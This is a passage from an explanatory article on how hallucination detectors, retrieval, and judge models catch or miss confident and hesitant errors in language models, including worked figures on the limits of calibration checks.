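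### What detectors respond to

Kim and colleagues tested this on 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. They call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt, regardless of the model's internal probabilities, and sort errors into three groups. An error is prompt-dependent if the model answers correctly under at least one variation. It is persistent if the model answers wrongly under all of them and never expresses doubt. In the third group, the model also answers wrongly every time but expresses doubt at least once.

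The table shows averages for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty. "Invited" means that one variation included an instruction for the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| | Persistent | Prompt-dependent | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, not invited | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, not invited | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
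| Missed by detectors, invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, not invited | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |

The methods missed errors least often when the answer expressed doubt, and they gave those answers the highest average hallucination scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty. Such a detector adds little for readers, who can already see the words "I'm not sure". The conclusion is somewhat too strong for these figures, because the methods still caught about half or more of the errors in every group. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 points or more. Catching errors is also weak evidence by itself that a detector works, since one that flags every answer would catch every error.

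The invitation to say "I don't know" moved most of the persistent errors into the group with expressed doubt and left only 4% as persistent. However, a single expression of doubt across all the variations was enough to move an error, so a user who asks once may still get a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. The remaining persistent errors were also the hardest to detect.

Detectors that used signals in the wording worked best for expressed doubt and worst for persistent errors, which contain no doubtful wording. Those that used signals from internal activity worked best for persistent errors, in line with the results for probes in *HACK*.

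Longer reasoning might make a model more confident in a wrong answer, because each new step builds on the earlier ones. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes this mechanism and tests it on 47 trick questions. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer to a logic question with no reasoning and with a little reasoning, stating 100% confidence both times.

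The overall results don't show that longer reasoning causes overconfidence. Only the 8-billion-parameter model was tested at several reasoning lengths, and its calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. The paper also reports average confidence more than 25 percentage points above accuracy at every length. These two sets of figures can't both be right, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. Fewer than half of the 1,368 requests produced a valid response.

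### Where sources break the argument

The argument from shared weights doesn't apply to a source, because the source's text doesn't come from the weights. With the archive page in its input, a model can copy "Greta Holm" even if it strongly associates the bridge with Reuss. But this works only if the system searches, finds a correct source and reads it properly.

Some systems, such as Self-RAG, let the model decide when to search. If a system searched only when certainty fell below the thresholds that Simhi and colleagues used, 10% to 40% of the errors in their first study would not trigger a search. Searching for every claim avoids this problem, but it takes longer and can bring in poor passages that mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

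The search can also fail to find the missing fact. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors, though the other methods corrected far fewer. When a search finds nothing useful, the model again has an incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing whether or not the system can search.

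If the search finds only the tourist leaflet, the claim about Reuss passes the support test, and the evidence matches the model's memory. A genuine page about the wrong bridge or drug can have a similar effect.

The judge model that compares a claim with its source can also be confidently wrong. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 9,852 items, including 2,675 answers that the judges had to compare with a supplied source. A general-purpose model, gpt-6-sol, was the strongest overall. The other five, including gpt-6-luna, return only a verdict and its probability.

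| Judge | Decisions with confidence of at least 90% | Share of its errors made at that level |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 88% | 69% |
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 47% |

Nearly half or more of these judges' errors occur at high confidence because most of their decisions do, not because they are wrong more often when confident. Suppose gpt-6-sol makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong, which is plausible given its balanced accuracy of 77% to 83%. At the rates in the table, 138 of its 880 confident decisions would be wrong (16%), compared with 62 of the other 120 (52%).

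The confidence score is therefore useful for deciding what to check first. A person who rechecked only the 120 less confident decisions would find errors in about half of them. But they would miss 138 of the 200 errors, and couldn't use the scores to distinguish these from the 742 correct decisions made with the same high confidence.

Judges with similar overall accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. When comparing answers with a source, three judges had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%. Of these, gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the answers with unsupported or conflicting content and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the good ones, while Perplexity's judge missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. For evidence-bound generation, a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, because the unsupported claim reaches the reader with a citation attached. On the same task, gpt-6-luna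 was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 55% and 95%.

Liu and colleagues also had the best judge pass its least confident decisions to another judge. For comparisons with a source, this raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%. This step can't correct a confident misreading, because the first judge never passes it on.

### The errors that remain

A check that mostly catches hesitant errors leaves a larger share of confident ones. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, 60 hesitant and 40 confident. A check that fixes 80% of the hesitant errors and 10% of the confident ones leaves 12 hesitant errors and 36 confident ones.

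| | Hesitant | Confident | Total | Confident share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Fixed by the check | 48 | 4 | 52 | 8% |
| After the check | 12 | 36 | 48 | 75% |

The check is worth having, since it removes more than half of the errors. But a reader who treats hesitant wording as a warning would have been warned about 60 of the original 100 errors, and would be warned about only 12 of the remaining 48. Confident errors now also offer more room for improvement. Fixing every remaining hesitant error would remove another 12, while raising the share of confident errors it fixes from 10% to 50% would remove another 16.

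As errors become rarer, an operator also has to check more answers to find them. If 36 of 1,000 answers are confident errors, an operator who checks 20 at random has a 48% chance of seeing none.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives limits on measuring whether a model's confidence is justified. If *m* is the number of answers checked against the truth and ε is the error rate, miscalibration is undetectable when *m* × ε is below about 1. Above that level, the best possible estimate of the calibration error is still off by roughly

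$$\left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

where *L* is how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. With 1,000 checked answers and *L* = 1, the uncertainty is about 0.046 for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and about 0.022 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The second figure is smaller, but it is more than twice the error rate it is meant to assess. Choosing which answers to check, instead of sampling at random, reduces the uncertainty considerably. In practice, an operator could deliberately include answers that the model gave with high confidence.

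Wang also proves that a model can't measure its own calibration without known answers. If a model behaves identically in two towns, one where Reuss designed the bridge and one where Holm did, any self-evaluation must give the same result in both and be wrong in at least one. Wang calls this "zero information", which is too strong for practical purposes. The proof concerns the worst case, and in Wang's own tests, models' confidence did predict whether their answers were right. Still, someone has to compare a sample of answers with the truth before relying on a model's confidence.

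Tong and colleagues match a detection method to each cause of error: outside evidence for missing or wrong knowledge, keyword removal for misleading context, and uncertainty measures for unstable reasoning. The table extends this to errors that come from the sources or the judge.

| Error | Example | Checks that can catch it | How it can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge, with doubt | Five samples give four different names | Agreement across samples, followed by a search or abstention | The search finds nothing and the model guesses |
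| Missing knowledge, stated confidently | Every sample names Reuss because he is better known | A search for every claim | The passages don't mention the designer |
| Wrong knowledge | The model learned the leaflet's mistake | A reliable source | The source repeats the mistake |
| Unused knowledge | The model names Holm when asked in other words | Keyword removal, an internal probe or a source | Most wordings still produce Reuss |
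| Unstable reasoning | The same sum gives different results | Voting, a calculator or a test run | Most samples share the slip, and no tool can test the step |
| False source | The leaflet credits Reuss | Comparison with an independent source | The search returns only the leaflet |
| Misread source | A judge accepts a page about the other Velmar Bridge | A second judge on every claim, or a person who reads the passage | Both judges misread it and nobody opens the page |
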